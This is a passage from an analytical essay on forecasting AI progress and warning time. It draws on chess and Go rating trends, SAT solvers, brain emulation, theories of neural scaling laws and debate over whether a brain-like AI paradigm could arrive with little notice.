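| 2.2 million to 17.5 million | 3,240 to 3,302 | 21 |

A forecaster who extended the slope of the third row would have expected another 210 Elo from the next three doublings, but Stockfish gained 62. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* reports the same flattening in over 110,000 games. In a March 2026 post on a computer-chess forum, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Blass wrote that doubling the speed of a top program adds almost no Elo, compared with about 70 in the past. Frequent draws between very strong programs may partly explain the flattening.

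The curve also differs between programs. Stockfish 8 gained less than 70 Elo per doubling once it searched more than about a million positions per move, while Houdini 3, a program from 2013, reached that point at about four million. A forecaster has to measure the curve again when the software changes, just as with a change in a language model's training recipe.

### Predicting a computer champion

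In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He had no record of ratings to extrapolate, and he was wrong by thirty years. In 1968 David Levy, an international master, bet that no computer would beat him in a match by 1978, and he won the bet.

Forecasts improved once programs had ratings to plot. In 1990 the inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated the ratings and predicted that a computer would beat the best human players by 2000. Four years later, L. Stephen Coles calculated that the best programs had gained about 40 Elo a year since 1960. Starting from 2,000 in 1980, a program that gained 40 points a year would reach 2,860, Garry Kasparov's rating when he was champion, in about 2001. At 50 points a year, it would reach that rating in 1997. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in May 1997, according to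 AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*. The match was short and close, so the exact year was partly luck, but a forecast made well ahead that misses by only a few years is very good.

The date also depended on how much was spent on hardware. Deep Blue was a supercomputer with special chess hardware, while the Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs on standard home computers. Its top program was rated 1,631 in 1984. At 50 points a year, home computers would have reached Kasparov's level in about 2008, and they did so in about 2005. Both trends were useful, but someone who watched only home computers would have expected a champion about a decade after IBM built one.

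The Swedish ratings rose steadily. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, found that the largest jump between 1984 and 2018 came in 2008 and was worth about four years of normal progress. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) links it to a change in hardware, but Grace found that the association had switched to faster computers just as a much stronger program, Rybka 3, took the lead. Rating lists that kept the same hardware also recorded a jump.

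This regularity came from better software as well as faster computers. The Stockfish experiment suggests that a home computer from about 1997 could have played at Kasparov's level if it had run Stockfish 8, while the programs of the time needed hardware from about 2006. A forecaster who knew exactly how one program's strength increased with computer speed, and exactly how fast computers would become, would therefore have predicted this level of play years too late. Extrapolating ratings over time worked better because the ratings also reflected improvements in software.

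A blog post from Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, used this steady trend to argue that exponential growth in inputs can produce much slower growth in performance. Some readers replied that Elo is logarithmic. By the formula for playing strength used earlier for Hex, gaining 50 Elo a year means strength rises by a third each year and doubles about every 2.4 years. Others objected that the old trend no longer mattered because AlphaZero had changed the method. Go tests that objection better than chess does.

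### AlphaGo and the trend in Go

Go players often offset a difference in skill by giving the weaker player extra stones at the start. Grace found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. In 2006 programmers began to use Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates a position by playing many partly random games from it to the end. Zen19, a version of one of the best such programs, rose by close to one rank (about one stone) a year from 2009 to 2013.

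In 2014 Crazy Stone, another leading program, beat the professional Norimoto Yoda with a four-stone head start. If it improved by one stone a year, it would catch up with him in about 2018. Its programmer, Rémi Coulom, guessed that a computer might need ten more years to beat a top professional without a head start. But in October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by 5 games to 0, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by 4 to 1.

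The simple extrapolation gave a date about two years too late, and the expert's guess was about eight years too late. This comparison makes the extrapolation look slightly better than it should, because the extrapolation starts from a single match and an observer might have chosen a different line. Zen had reached strong amateur level by 2011, and the best programs were still near the level of the top amateurs in 2015, so the trend could have seemed to be flattening.

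DeepMind didn't announce its victory over Fan until late January 2016, so the public saw the first evidence only about six weeks before the match with Lee, who expected to win. People had decades of warning in a looser sense. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs took over 30 years to get from beginner level to superhuman. People were surprised by how quickly programs covered the last part of that range.

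People still disagree about whether AlphaGo broke the trend. *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse*, an essay on Grace's findings, describes gradual progress followed by "a pretty big leap", and some commentators put AlphaGo at least a decade ahead of schedule. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures such leaps by how many years of earlier progress they equal, and counts only those of at least ten years as substantial. Its completed case studies include chess but not Go. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* mentions a similar claim about AlphaZero, but the project had not investigated it.

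The size of the leap depends on the measure. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo gave Crazy Stone a four-stone handicap and won 77% of the games. That puts the gap at more than four stones, or a little over four years of progress at the old rate, well short of ten years. Without a handicap, AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other programs, which corresponds to a lead of almost 1,100 Elo points.

Miles Brundage, a researcher in AI policy, argued in 2016 that AlphaGo was less surprising given its hardware and DeepMind's effort. But hardware alone can't explain its lead over older Go programs. According to Grace, those programs gained about 100 Elo per doubling of computing power, and less as they got stronger, so they would have needed at least 1,800 times the hardware to close the 1,100 Elo gap. AlphaGo had that lead on a single machine, and running it on a cluster added only about 200 Elo.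 Most of the leap must have come from its neural networks, although this comparison leaves out the large amount of compute used to train them.

The record is mixed on whether a trend gives warning only while the method stays the same. Chess programmers kept changing their software, and the trend continued. Go programs still improved by about a stone a year on average after programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, although the early ratings are partly guesswork and could hide a change in speed. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined a new method with more effort than had gone into earlier Go programs, most of which were written by individuals, pairs or university groups. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a wiki page that collects arguments on the subject, asks whether the leap would have happened if there had been money in Go earlier, and how many unpublished versions come before each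 public one. DeepMind's staff may have watched AlphaGo improve gradually over many versions.

### Solvers and knowledge bases

Symbolic systems work with explicit logical statements instead of learned parameters. SAT solvers, which are among the symbolic systems with the best track records, take a logical formula and look for a combination of true and false values that satisfies it. Engineers use them to check computer chip designs, among other things.

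*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) tested 20-year-old solvers on new computers and modern solvers on 20-year-old computers. It found that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. Grace looked at competitions held in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and found that solvers improved by an average of 5–15% a year, depending on the type of problem. In one set of randomly generated problems, however, solvers became slower on problems that had taken less than a second but cut the time for the hardest ones by about three quarters each year.

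Progress on a single problem can be very abrupt. João Marques-Silva, a SAT researcher, collected solving times for several well-known problems. One took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996. Solvers failed to finish another within 3,000 seconds in 1998 but needed only 2.9 seconds in 2001, and they still couldn't solve a third. Marques-Silva chose these examples to illustrate fast progress, so a forecaster who relied on them would greatly overestimate progress on the average problem. The examples also show that average progress is a poor guide to when a given problem will become solvable, much as a language model's average loss is a poor guide to when it will gain a given ability.

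The same caution applies to solvers for mixed integer programming, a type of optimization problem that companies use for planning and scheduling. Some of these solvers doubled in speed roughly every year, and researchers later compared versions of one of them, CPLEX, on 1,852 real problems. But for one type of linear programming, a simpler relative, algorithms became 3,300 times faster in the years up to 2004 and then barely improved between 2004 and 2011, so a forecast that extrapolated the trend in 2004 would have been badly wrong.

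Even a reliable speed-up may increase ability only slightly. If the solving time doubles with each variable added to a problem, a solver that is twice as fast can handle only one more variable in the same time. Records for factoring large numbers grew by about 5.5 digits a year over two decades, while the computing time used to set them rose about ten-thousand-fold. Progress was slow for the effort, but a forecaster could still predict roughly which numbers would be safe from factoring in five years, provided nobody found a much better algorithm.

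Nothing comparable seems to exist for Cyc, the best-known attempt to build intelligence from hand-written knowledge. Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984. His team wrote common-sense facts as logical statements, such as "dead people don't buy things", and a program combined them to draw conclusions. Lenat hoped that once Cyc knew enough, it could learn the rest by reading.

In 1986 Douglas Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules. The team eventually entered tens of millions of statements, though not all of them were rules. The developers published the size of the knowledge base and the years of work behind it, but they don't appear to have published how well Cyc performed at each size. An observer could therefore forecast how many statements Cyc would contain in five years, but not whether or when it would start learning by itself.

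### What brain emulation has measured

Whole brain emulation would mean scanning a brain in great detail and building a software model that behaves like the original because it works the same way. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out a roadmap whose three main parts are scanning the brain, translating the scans into a model, and running it. It proposes milestones from a tiny worm through insects or snails and mice to humans. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the well-defined goal made emulation easier to plan for than AI, where nobody had a clear measure of the distance to success.

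Sandberg and Bostrom expected some parts of the roadmap to be much easier to forecast than others. A huge market unrelated to emulation drives improvements in computers, so forecasters can extend existing trends. They considered specialized steps, such as identifying every type of cell and synapse automatically, the hardest to predict, because few researchers work on them and little money depends on the outcome. The field was still small in 2025, when *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimated that fewer than 500 people worked directly on its goals.

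Their report does contain several trends. Since 2008, the amount of information that researchers can record from living neurons, counting both the number of neurons and how often each is measured, has grown about a hundredfold, doubling roughly every two and a half years. The cost of mapping a neuron and its connections fell from an estimated $16,500 for the worm *C. elegans*, first mapped in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Researchers have also used large GPU clusters to simulate networks approaching the size of the human brain, though with very simplified neurons.

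At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain with 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion. That agrees with the low end of a 2023 estimate that Schons quotes in *Building Brains on a Computer*: $7–21 billion for people to check the computer's tracing of each neuron, plus $200–300 million for imaging. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so a map would cost about $8.6 trillion. If the cost kept falling at its average rate since 1986, it would reach $1 billion in about 70 years. This trend is unreliable because it rests on two data points from different animals. Most of the cost is also human checking, which better AI could make much cheaper.

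No published curve links the accuracy or completeness of a brain emulation to what it can do. Nobody knows whether a human emulation with 90% of its connections correct would think almost normally, think badly or not work at all. *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, yet about forty years after researchers mapped them, models based on the map reproduce only specific behaviours. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the first standard benchmarks now test how well models predict neural activity, but that researchers still haven't agreed on criteria for judging an emulation. They want tests that also cover behaviour and responses to controlled interference with the brain.

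*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), from the State of Brain Emulation Report, lists projects for funders, including better benchmarks and an equivalent of Epoch AI that would track trends in emulation.

### Which requirement comes last

Without such a curve, warning time depends heavily on the order in which the technologies arrive. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, treats emulation as possible only when every requirement is in place:

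T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

T is the date of the first emulation of a human brain. The other three are the dates when a project can afford enough computing power, when someone can scan a whole human brain, and when researchers understand enough to turn the scan into a working model.

If computing power is the last thing brain emulation needs, people will have plenty of warning. Researchers will already have emulated small animals, and anyone can estimate from the price of computers when emulating a human brain will become affordable. If neuroscience is last, a breakthrough could arrive suddenly, perhaps after a long period of little apparent progress.

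Chess and Go fit this argument fairly well. By 1980 chess programmers had a method that improved with speed, and they mostly needed faster machines and steady refinements, so the ratings showed roughly when they would succeed. Go programs lacked a good enough method for judging positions, and when DeepMind found one, computers were already fast enough to use it.

The order also affects how many emulations could soon follow the first. In Sandberg's model, if hardware comes last, the first human emulation costs between $1 million and $1 billion to run. If neuroscience or scanning comes last, computers may have become far cheaper in the meantime. In about a quarter of such scenarios, a million dollars buys several billion emulations or more, and in a tenth it buys at least 10¹⁶, though Sandberg is unsure how plausible the most extreme cases are. Society would then have little time to adjust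 before there were very many emulations.

Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios with randomly chosen dates and requirements. Hardware was the last to be ready in 56% of them, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. With another set of data on computer prices, neuroscience was last in 51% and hardware in 32%. Sandberg acknowledges that the percentages mostly reflect his own guesses, so they deserve little weight.

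More recent evidence makes hardware less likely to be the main obstacle to brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues report that data for models is severely lacking, and that researchers still can't reliably work out what a neuron does from its structure. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* describes a widening gap between the size of the brains researchers can map and how much of those brains' activity they can record. Detailed models of mammal brains still require computers with more memory and faster connections, but those improvements are easier to forecast than progress in understanding how neurons work.

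Observers might still get some warning from scanning. Schons reports that imaging a mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years. A human brain has over a thousand times as many neurons, so a project to scan one would be hard to hide. But medical researchers may well develop cheap scanning for their own purposes first, and then a breakthrough in neuroscience could lead to a human emulation without any large project for outsiders to notice.

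## Why do smooth laws arise, and what kind of AI would lack them?

Researchers found scaling laws empirically, and a curve measured on one kind of AI doesn't show whether another kind would have one. To judge that, a forecaster needs some idea of why the curves are smooth. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the leading explanation, that a smooth curve is the sum of a great many small jumps.

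### A sum of small jumps

Their model rests on three assumptions:

1. Predicting text takes many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, such as continuing a numbered list or recalling a particular fact. A network has either learned one of these or it hasn't. Michaud and colleagues call them quanta.
2. Networks learn the most useful skills first. A larger network gets further down the same list.
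3. The frequencies with which the skills are useful follow Zipf's law.

Zipf's law originally described how often words appear. In a large body of English text, the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common one, and the third about a third as often. In general, the k-th most common item has a frequency p_k proportional to k^(−s), where s is the Zipf exponent. For words, s is about 1.

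Suppose that each token depends on one skill, and that the loss on those tokens is b before the network learns the skill and a afterwards. A network that has learned the first n skills then has an average loss of

L(n) = a + (b − a)·(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The second bracket is the share of tokens that depend on skills the network still lacks. Approximating this sum by an integral gives

L(n) − a ∝ n^(−(s − 1))

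That is a power law. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, then n is proportional to the model's size, N, and the reducible loss falls as N^(−(s − 1)). A similar argument works for data. If a network needs m examples to learn a skill, then after D training tokens it will have learned every skill down to the one for which D·p_n = m, and the reducible loss falls as D^(−(s − 1)/s).

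The table shows a made-up example with s = 1.5, in which learning a skill cuts the loss on that skill's tokens from 3 to 1.

| Skills learned | Average loss | Fall in average loss from the next skill |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.472 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 1.153 | 0.00075 |
| 1,000 | 1.048 | 0.000024 |
| 10,000 | 1.015 | 0.0000008 |

Learning each skill suddenly lowers the loss by 2 on the tokens that need it, but after the first hundred skills, the effect of any single one is too small to see on a chart of average loss. The chart would show a smooth curve, with ten times as many skills cutting the reducible loss to about a third. This would explain how a language model's loss can be predictable while some of its abilities seem to improve suddenly.

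Michaud and colleagues suggest that forecasters could predict when a skill will appear by estimating how often it helps to predict the training text. A skill that helps with one token in a billion and takes 1,000 examples to learn should appear after about a trillion tokens. This would be a valuable warning, but it is so far only a suggestion, and the forecaster would have to know what the skill is, which tokens depend on it and how many examples it takes to learn.

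### How well the model fits

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data made up of 500 tasks, whose frequencies followed a Zipf law with an exponent of 1.4. In each task, a network had to determine whether three particular positions in a string of 100 zeros and ones held an odd or even number of ones. Average loss fell as a power law in model size, data and training time, while loss on each individual task stayed flat and then dropped. The mechanism therefore works when the data have the right structure.

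The evidence from real text is less clear. Michaud and colleagues examined Pythia, a public series of language models, and found some tokens on which loss dropped suddenly at a particular model size. On most tokens, though, it fell at several sizes, perhaps because most tokens depend on several skills at once. They acknowledge that a process without jumps might be a simpler explanation, and say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

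They also tried to measure the Zipf exponent directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those that would change its parameters in similar ways during training, on the theory that such tokens use the same skill. The group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24. The Pythia models' loss fell with model size with an exponent of 0.083, which implies a Zipf exponent of 1.083. The two figures are compatible, because the first is uncertain by at least 0.2, but this is a weak test, since Zipf exponents from 1.04 to 1.44 would imply loss exponents from roughly half to five times the measured one.

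The target was probably too low. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) pointed out that Michaud and colleagues had fitted the Pythia losses without a floor, which nearly halves the fitted exponent. Correcting this would raise the implied Zipf exponent to about 1.16, closer to the measured one. However, *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps, though it predicts the effect of model size well.

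### Other explanations

The main rival to the quantization model explains scaling without separate skills. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) treat the data as points on a smooth surface with d dimensions, which a network divides into small regions with a prediction for each. Halving the width of the regions takes 2^d times as many parameters or examples, so the exponent is proportional to 1/d. Their results on artificial data, where they could choose d, agreed with this, but the relationship was less clear on standard datasets. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* tries to unify the two accounts.

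Both accounts trace the exponent to the structure of the data. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) do so too in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, but they start from something they can measure. The connection between two words weakens with distance, so a model needs more text to detect connections between words that are far apart. They measured how quickly these connections weaken and how quickly extra context makes the next token easier to predict, then used both rates to calculate how fast loss should fall with more data. Their prediction matched the results from small transformers trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. They wrote that no earlier theory could predict the exponents for any modern language model. Their own theory applies only when data is the limiting factor.

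Other researchers think the structure of the data matters much less. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, built so that the data contained no power law. The loss still followed a power law, which fitted it far better than an exponential curve did. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, point out that networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. When the overlap is strong, loss is inversely proportional to the network's width for a wide range of feature frequencies, but when it is weak, loss depends on those frequencies, much as in the quantization model.

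Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents of today's language models are fixed. Part of their argument concerns the softmax, which turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities. As a model grows more confident, the softmax makes each further adjustment smaller, so the loss falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time. They predict a compute exponent of 1/6 (about 0.167), close to the 0.178 from the Chinchilla work. On this view, better data would lower the loss curve without making it steeper.

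The disagreement affects whether we should expect power laws in other kinds of AI. If power laws come from data, anything that learns from similar data might have them. If they come from the softmax and overlapping features, we would have no reason to expect a symbolic system to follow the same law, even if it learned from the same text.

### A test on board games

Neumann and Gros (NeurIPS 2025) tested the quantization model on AlphaZero. Nobody has a list of the skills a game player needs, so they used board positions in place of skills.

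The frequencies of positions in AlphaZero's games followed Zipf's law, with exponents of about 0.8 to 1.0, because games branch. In a simple game, players might choose at random between two moves each turn, with only one way to reach each position. After one turn there are 2 positions, each of which occurs in half of all games. After ten turns there are 1,024, each of which occurs in about one game in a thousand. If all the positions are ranked from most to least common, the n-th one has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/n. The frequencies in this simple game fall in steps, which the rules of real games smooth out. Openings in human chess and Go games also follow Zipf's law, but AlphaZero learned without human games, so human taste can't be the cause.

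The agents predicted the results of common positions most accurately, and their errors grew as positions became rarer. The quantization model predicts this order, but it is surprising because the common positions are the harder ones. They come early in the game, when the most continuations are possible, and a conventional solver takes far longer to work them out. Still, almost any learner that tries to reduce its average error would give priority to what it sees most, so the result supports the model's order of learning more than its claim that learning happens in separate jumps.

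Neumann and Gros then changed how often positions occurred. After its search, AlphaZero chooses move i with probability

π_i = V_i^(1/T) / Σ V_j^(1/T)

V_i is the number of times the search visited move i, and T is the temperature. Suppose the search visited one move 200 times and the only other move 100 times. The agent then plays the first move 67% of the time at T = 1, 80% at T = 0.5, and more than 99.9% at T = 0.1. At low temperatures, agents therefore repeat the same popular games, and the frequencies of the remaining positions fall off more steeply.

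When Neumann and Gros varied the temperature in Connect Four matches, the exponent that relates playing strength to network size changed along with the Zipf exponent. Worse play can't explain this, because the agents were equally likely to choose a best move at every temperature in the range studied. The experiment shows that the scaling of strength depends on which positions come up in play. But the temperature changed only in matches after training, so the experiment doesn't show whether different experience during training would produce a different law.

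The details fit the quantization model less well. The model predicts low error on the positions a network has learned and high error on the rest, with a sharp step between them. Neumann and Gros found a gradual rise, probably because what an agent learns about one position helps with similar ones. They also found a curved relation between the two exponents, whereas the model predicts a straight line.

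The Zipf exponents are a more basic problem. The formula relating loss to model size has an exponent of s − 1, so it works only if s is above 1. With s between 0.8 and 1.0, it implies that larger networks should not improve, yet they did. A real game has a limited number of positions, which keeps the sum finite, but the result is no longer a power law. At s = 1, for example, loss would fall in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of the number of positions learned. *Physics of Skill Learning* raises the same difficulty and offers an alternative model that gives more realistic exponents at s = 1. Positions may also be a poor stand-in for skills.

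### When larger agents got worse

Neumann and Gros also trained agents on Checkers and on Oware, a game in which players move seeds around a board and capture them. In both games, playing strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. The agents had not reached perfect play, since Oware agents trained with different settings became stronger.

They attribute the failure to the structure of the games. In Connect Four and Pentago, players keep adding pieces, so the number of possible positions keeps growing and any particular late position is rare. In Oware and Checkers, players remove pieces until few remain, and many games end in the same few positions. For instance, only 992 Checkers positions have just two kings on the board. When Oware positions are ranked by how common they are, nearly all of the top hundred are openings, but soon after that, late positions make up over 80%.

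Larger Oware networks had the capacity to learn these late positions, but they became less accurate on openings as a result. The network's accuracy matters more in openings, because a search can usually solve a late position without much help from the network, while an opening has far too many continuations. In the largest Oware agent, average error kept falling during training, but error on early positions fell, levelled off and then rose. Someone who watched only the average would have thought training was going well.

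The quantization model doesn't predict this, since it assumes that a network keeps the skills it has learned. Neumann and Gros suggest that AlphaZero's changing targets cause the difference. As the agents improve, the usual result of an opening changes, perhaps from a draw to a win for the first player, while a position one move from the end has the same result whoever is playing. Other researchers have found that changing targets can leave some of a network's neurons inactive. A small network that has learned only openings has to relearn them, but a large one already has a low average error because it predicts late positions well, and it may stop improving.

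This explanation remains a hypothesis. Removing late positions from the training data did not fix the problem in Oware, and in Checkers the late positions are harder to separate from the rest. Games of Go and chess don't narrow to a few common endings in the same way, so they may avoid this failure. But a forecaster who had only small Oware agents to study would have seen a good scaling law and no sign that it was about to reverse.

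### Conditions that favour a smooth law

No general theory establishes when a smooth law must exist. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) describes the origins of language models' scaling laws as still debated. Liu and Gore think different explanations may apply at different stages of training, and Neumann and Gros know of no complete explanation of scaling laws in any kind of reinforcement learning. Still, the successes and failures so far suggest four conditions that make a smooth law more likely.

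One explanation is that performance depends on many small skills, each of which helps by itself. In the invented example, the eleventh skill removes about 4% of the reducible loss, while the 1,001st removes only 0.05%. The skills may not need to follow Zipf's law, since the random walks contained no power law but the transformers still had tens of thousands of links to learn.

Smooth laws are also more likely when the distribution of training data stays stable, as it does for a language model's text. An RL agent's experience changes during training, which probably contributed to the failures in Oware and Checkers and to the reversal in Craftax, where agents stopped fighting once they had learned to enter the dungeon.

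Researchers also need a measure that tracks progress. In StarPilot and Craftax, Elo rose smoothly but the average score did not. In Oware, the average error hid the loss of the openings. Finally, the training recipe has to stay fixed or change only in ways researchers have measured.

The table gives a rough judgment for each kind of AI discussed so far:

| Kind of AI | Many small skills? | Stable experience? | Measure that tracks progress? | Fixed recipe? |
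|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models in pretraining | Yes | Yes, for a given mixture of text | Loss, though often not a particular ability | Within a series of models |
| AlphaZero in Hex, Connect Four and Pentago | Probably | Partly | Elo | Within a study |
| AlphaZero in Oware and Checkers | Probably | No | Elo | Within a study |
| RL agents in video games | Depends on the game | No | Elo; average score in some games | Within a study |
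| RL on language models | Probably | Partly: fixed problems, changing solutions | Pass rate on similar problems | Once developers have a stable recipe |
| Search-based chess programs | Yes | Doesn't apply | Elo | No |
| SAT solvers | Across many problems, but not on one | Doesn't apply | Solving time | No |
| Hand-built knowledge bases | Many facts, but unclear how they add up | Doesn't apply | None published | Unclear |
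| Brain emulation | Unknown | Doesn't apply | None agreed | No |

Language models in pretraining best meet the conditions for smooth scaling laws, and their laws are the best tested. But the conditions aren't strictly required. StarPilot agents' Elo ratings were fairly predictable even though the agents' experience changes as they learn.

The averaging argument may also apply to inventions instead of skills, which would explain why chess ratings rose steadily while programmers kept changing the software. If dozens of improvements each add a few Elo points, their sum rises steadily over the years, and forecasting it doesn't require predicting any one of them. The result is a trend over time rather than a law relating strength to compute, and it breaks when a single invention adds as much as several years of ordinary progress, as AlphaGo's neural networks did in Go.

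A smooth law is therefore least likely in an AI whose performance depends on a few large parts that all have to work. In the quantization model, the contributions of separate skills add up, so a network with half the skills is still useful on the tokens that need those skills. In other systems, the contributions may multiply, like the chances of getting each token of a long answer right. A system with 20 essential parts that each work 80% of the time would succeed only about 1% of the time.

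A brain emulation might be like this. Researchers could chart the accuracy of each part, and the charts might be smooth, but the researchers may not learn how the parts combine until an emulation works. A program built around one new idea about reasoning could be a more extreme case, because there would be little to measure until someone had the idea.

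## What would an AI paradigm without scaling laws mean for warning time?

With a scaling law, a forecaster can estimate how far away an ability is in one line of arithmetic. If the ability needs K times the compute of today's largest training runs, and that compute grows g-fold each year, the wait in years is

T = log K / log g

If the ability needs 100 times today's compute and compute grows fivefold a year, the wait is log 100 / log 5, or about 2.9 years. If the forecaster has misjudged the threshold by a factor of ten, the date moves by log 10 / log 5, or 1.4 years. An error in the growth rate can matter just as much. If compute grows 25-fold a year instead, the wait falls by half, because log 25 is twice log 5.

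Because compute grows exponentially, even a poor estimate of the threshold K gives a usable date. A forecaster who knows K only to within a factor of ten in either direction can still say that the ability will arrive in about 1.4 to 4.3 years. Without a scaling law, the forecaster has no estimate of K. The formula also assumes developers already use about as much compute as they can get. If a new method starts out on a few chips, its inventors could rent a data centre and multiply their compute a thousandfold within weeks, whatever the value of g.

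### Four ways to be without a law

An AI paradigm may have no scaling law. If performance stays near zero until the last essential part works, as could happen with brain emulation, observers can't predict when the system will work from more measurements of performance. They can only track progress on the parts or estimate how often similar inventions occur.

A law may also exist before anyone has fitted it. Researchers can still fit it and regain the warning, but this takes time. The first large public test of scaling in RL on language models came thirteen months after o1. Researchers may also overlook a method because it does badly in small experiments. Suppose that at 10¹⁸ operations a new method's reducible loss is 30% higher than the standard method's, but its exponent is 0.07 instead of 0.05. It will overtake the standard method when compute, C, is large enough that (C/10¹⁸)^0.02 reaches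 1.3, at about 5 × 10²³ operations. Researchers could predict this crossover by fitting both slopes, but they would reject the new method if they only compared scores at small scale.

Some past improvements to language models have helped more at larger scales. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested well-known innovations in small training runs and found that they accounted for less than a 10-fold gain in efficiency. An earlier estimate had put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. According to MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, most of the gain came from innovations that save more as compute grows, such as the switch from an older design to the transformer.

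Sometimes a scaling law predicts a quantity that nobody cares about for its own sake, such as a language model's loss. Observers can then predict when the loss will reach a certain value, but not when the ability that worries them will appear.

Finally, a system may cross the threshold within a single training run. A hundredfold increase in compute from one generation of models to the next takes years, but in a 100-day run at constant speed, the compute used so far rises a hundredfold between day 1 and day 100. Between hours 15 and 40 of one run, AlphaGo Zero went from about 2,400 Elo, around the level of the thousandth-best human, to about 4,000, somewhat above the best human. A law fitted to smaller runs could still give warning, but only if someone fits it before the large run starts.

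### A paradigm that would give almost no notice

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that such a paradigm is likely. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, points out that the human cortex seems to run roughly the same learning algorithm throughout. The brain's design has to fit in the genome and has barely changed since people lived on the African savannah, yet it has enabled people to invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple algorithm for general intelligence exists and that someone will eventually find it. He thinks language models lack it and will never reach superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in almost every field.

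Byrnes guesses that brain-like AI would need less than a thousandth of the compute that developers used to train language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the guess implies at most about 2 × 10²², a fifth of what Marin used for its largest Delphi model. A single gaming GPU might be enough. Byrnes doesn't defend this figure in the post, and it rests on his views about what the brain computes.

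Once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, Byrnes expects superintelligence to take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research and to arrive within 0 to 2 years. He reads AI 2027 as assuming millions of person-years of research between the same two points. At the fast end of his range, a single training run would take the AI from unimpressive to superintelligent, passing both points perhaps in the same week.

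Byrnes doesn't think developing the new paradigm will be easy, and guesses that it is 5 to 25 years away. But most of the hard work would happen before outsiders had a reason to pay attention. A new method will attract money and interest only once it does something that already capable language models can't, and Byrnes thinks nearly all its essential parts must be in place by then. Part of this argument would apply to any rival paradigm, brain-like or not, because the better language models become, the longer a rival will look unimportant.

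The forecast of almost no warning depends on three premises: that weak versions of the new AI will be of little use, that it needs little compute, and that few hard discoveries remain once it works at all. Ryan Greenblatt disputed all three in comments on *Foom & Doom 1*.

### Would weak versions be useful?

Language models became useful early because they learned from text people had written. *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that imitation still gives them most of their ability, even though developers now spend perhaps 20% of training compute on RL. Suppose an untrained network has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of solving some problem, imitation raises the chance to 1 in 1,000, and RL raises it to 90%. Imitation then accounts for about 322 doublings of the success rate and RL for about 10.

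Those last ten doublings turn a model that almost always fails into one that people can rely on, so counting doublings understates what RL contributes. The studies Byrnes cites also conflict. In one, models without RL could generally solve the same problems as models with it, given up to about a thousand tries. Another reported problems that only the RL-trained models ever solved. Byrnes warns against relying on such studies because they are dated and used open models instead of the best ones.

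AlphaZero learned without human games, and Byrnes points out that once it reached the level of a skilled human, it needed very little further research to become far better than any human. He expects brain-like AI to follow the same pattern, being useless for most of its development and then passing quickly through the human range.

Greenblatt replied that almost any paradigm can combine imitation with RL, so developers would train a brain-like method on huge amounts of human data to get useful results sooner. Byrnes doubted that this would help. He argued that if Alice doesn't understand something Bob says, she asks him what he means, and a module in her brain that made her repeat his words would only get in the way. Greenblatt answered that people do learn from each other, and that developers need only find some way to benefit from human data.

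The history of Go supports Greenblatt's view on this point. DeepMind's first AlphaGo learned from human games before it played against itself, and it reached the top human level before DeepMind had a version that learned from scratch. But one game is weak evidence either way. Unlike most real work, Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can easily check whether it played well.

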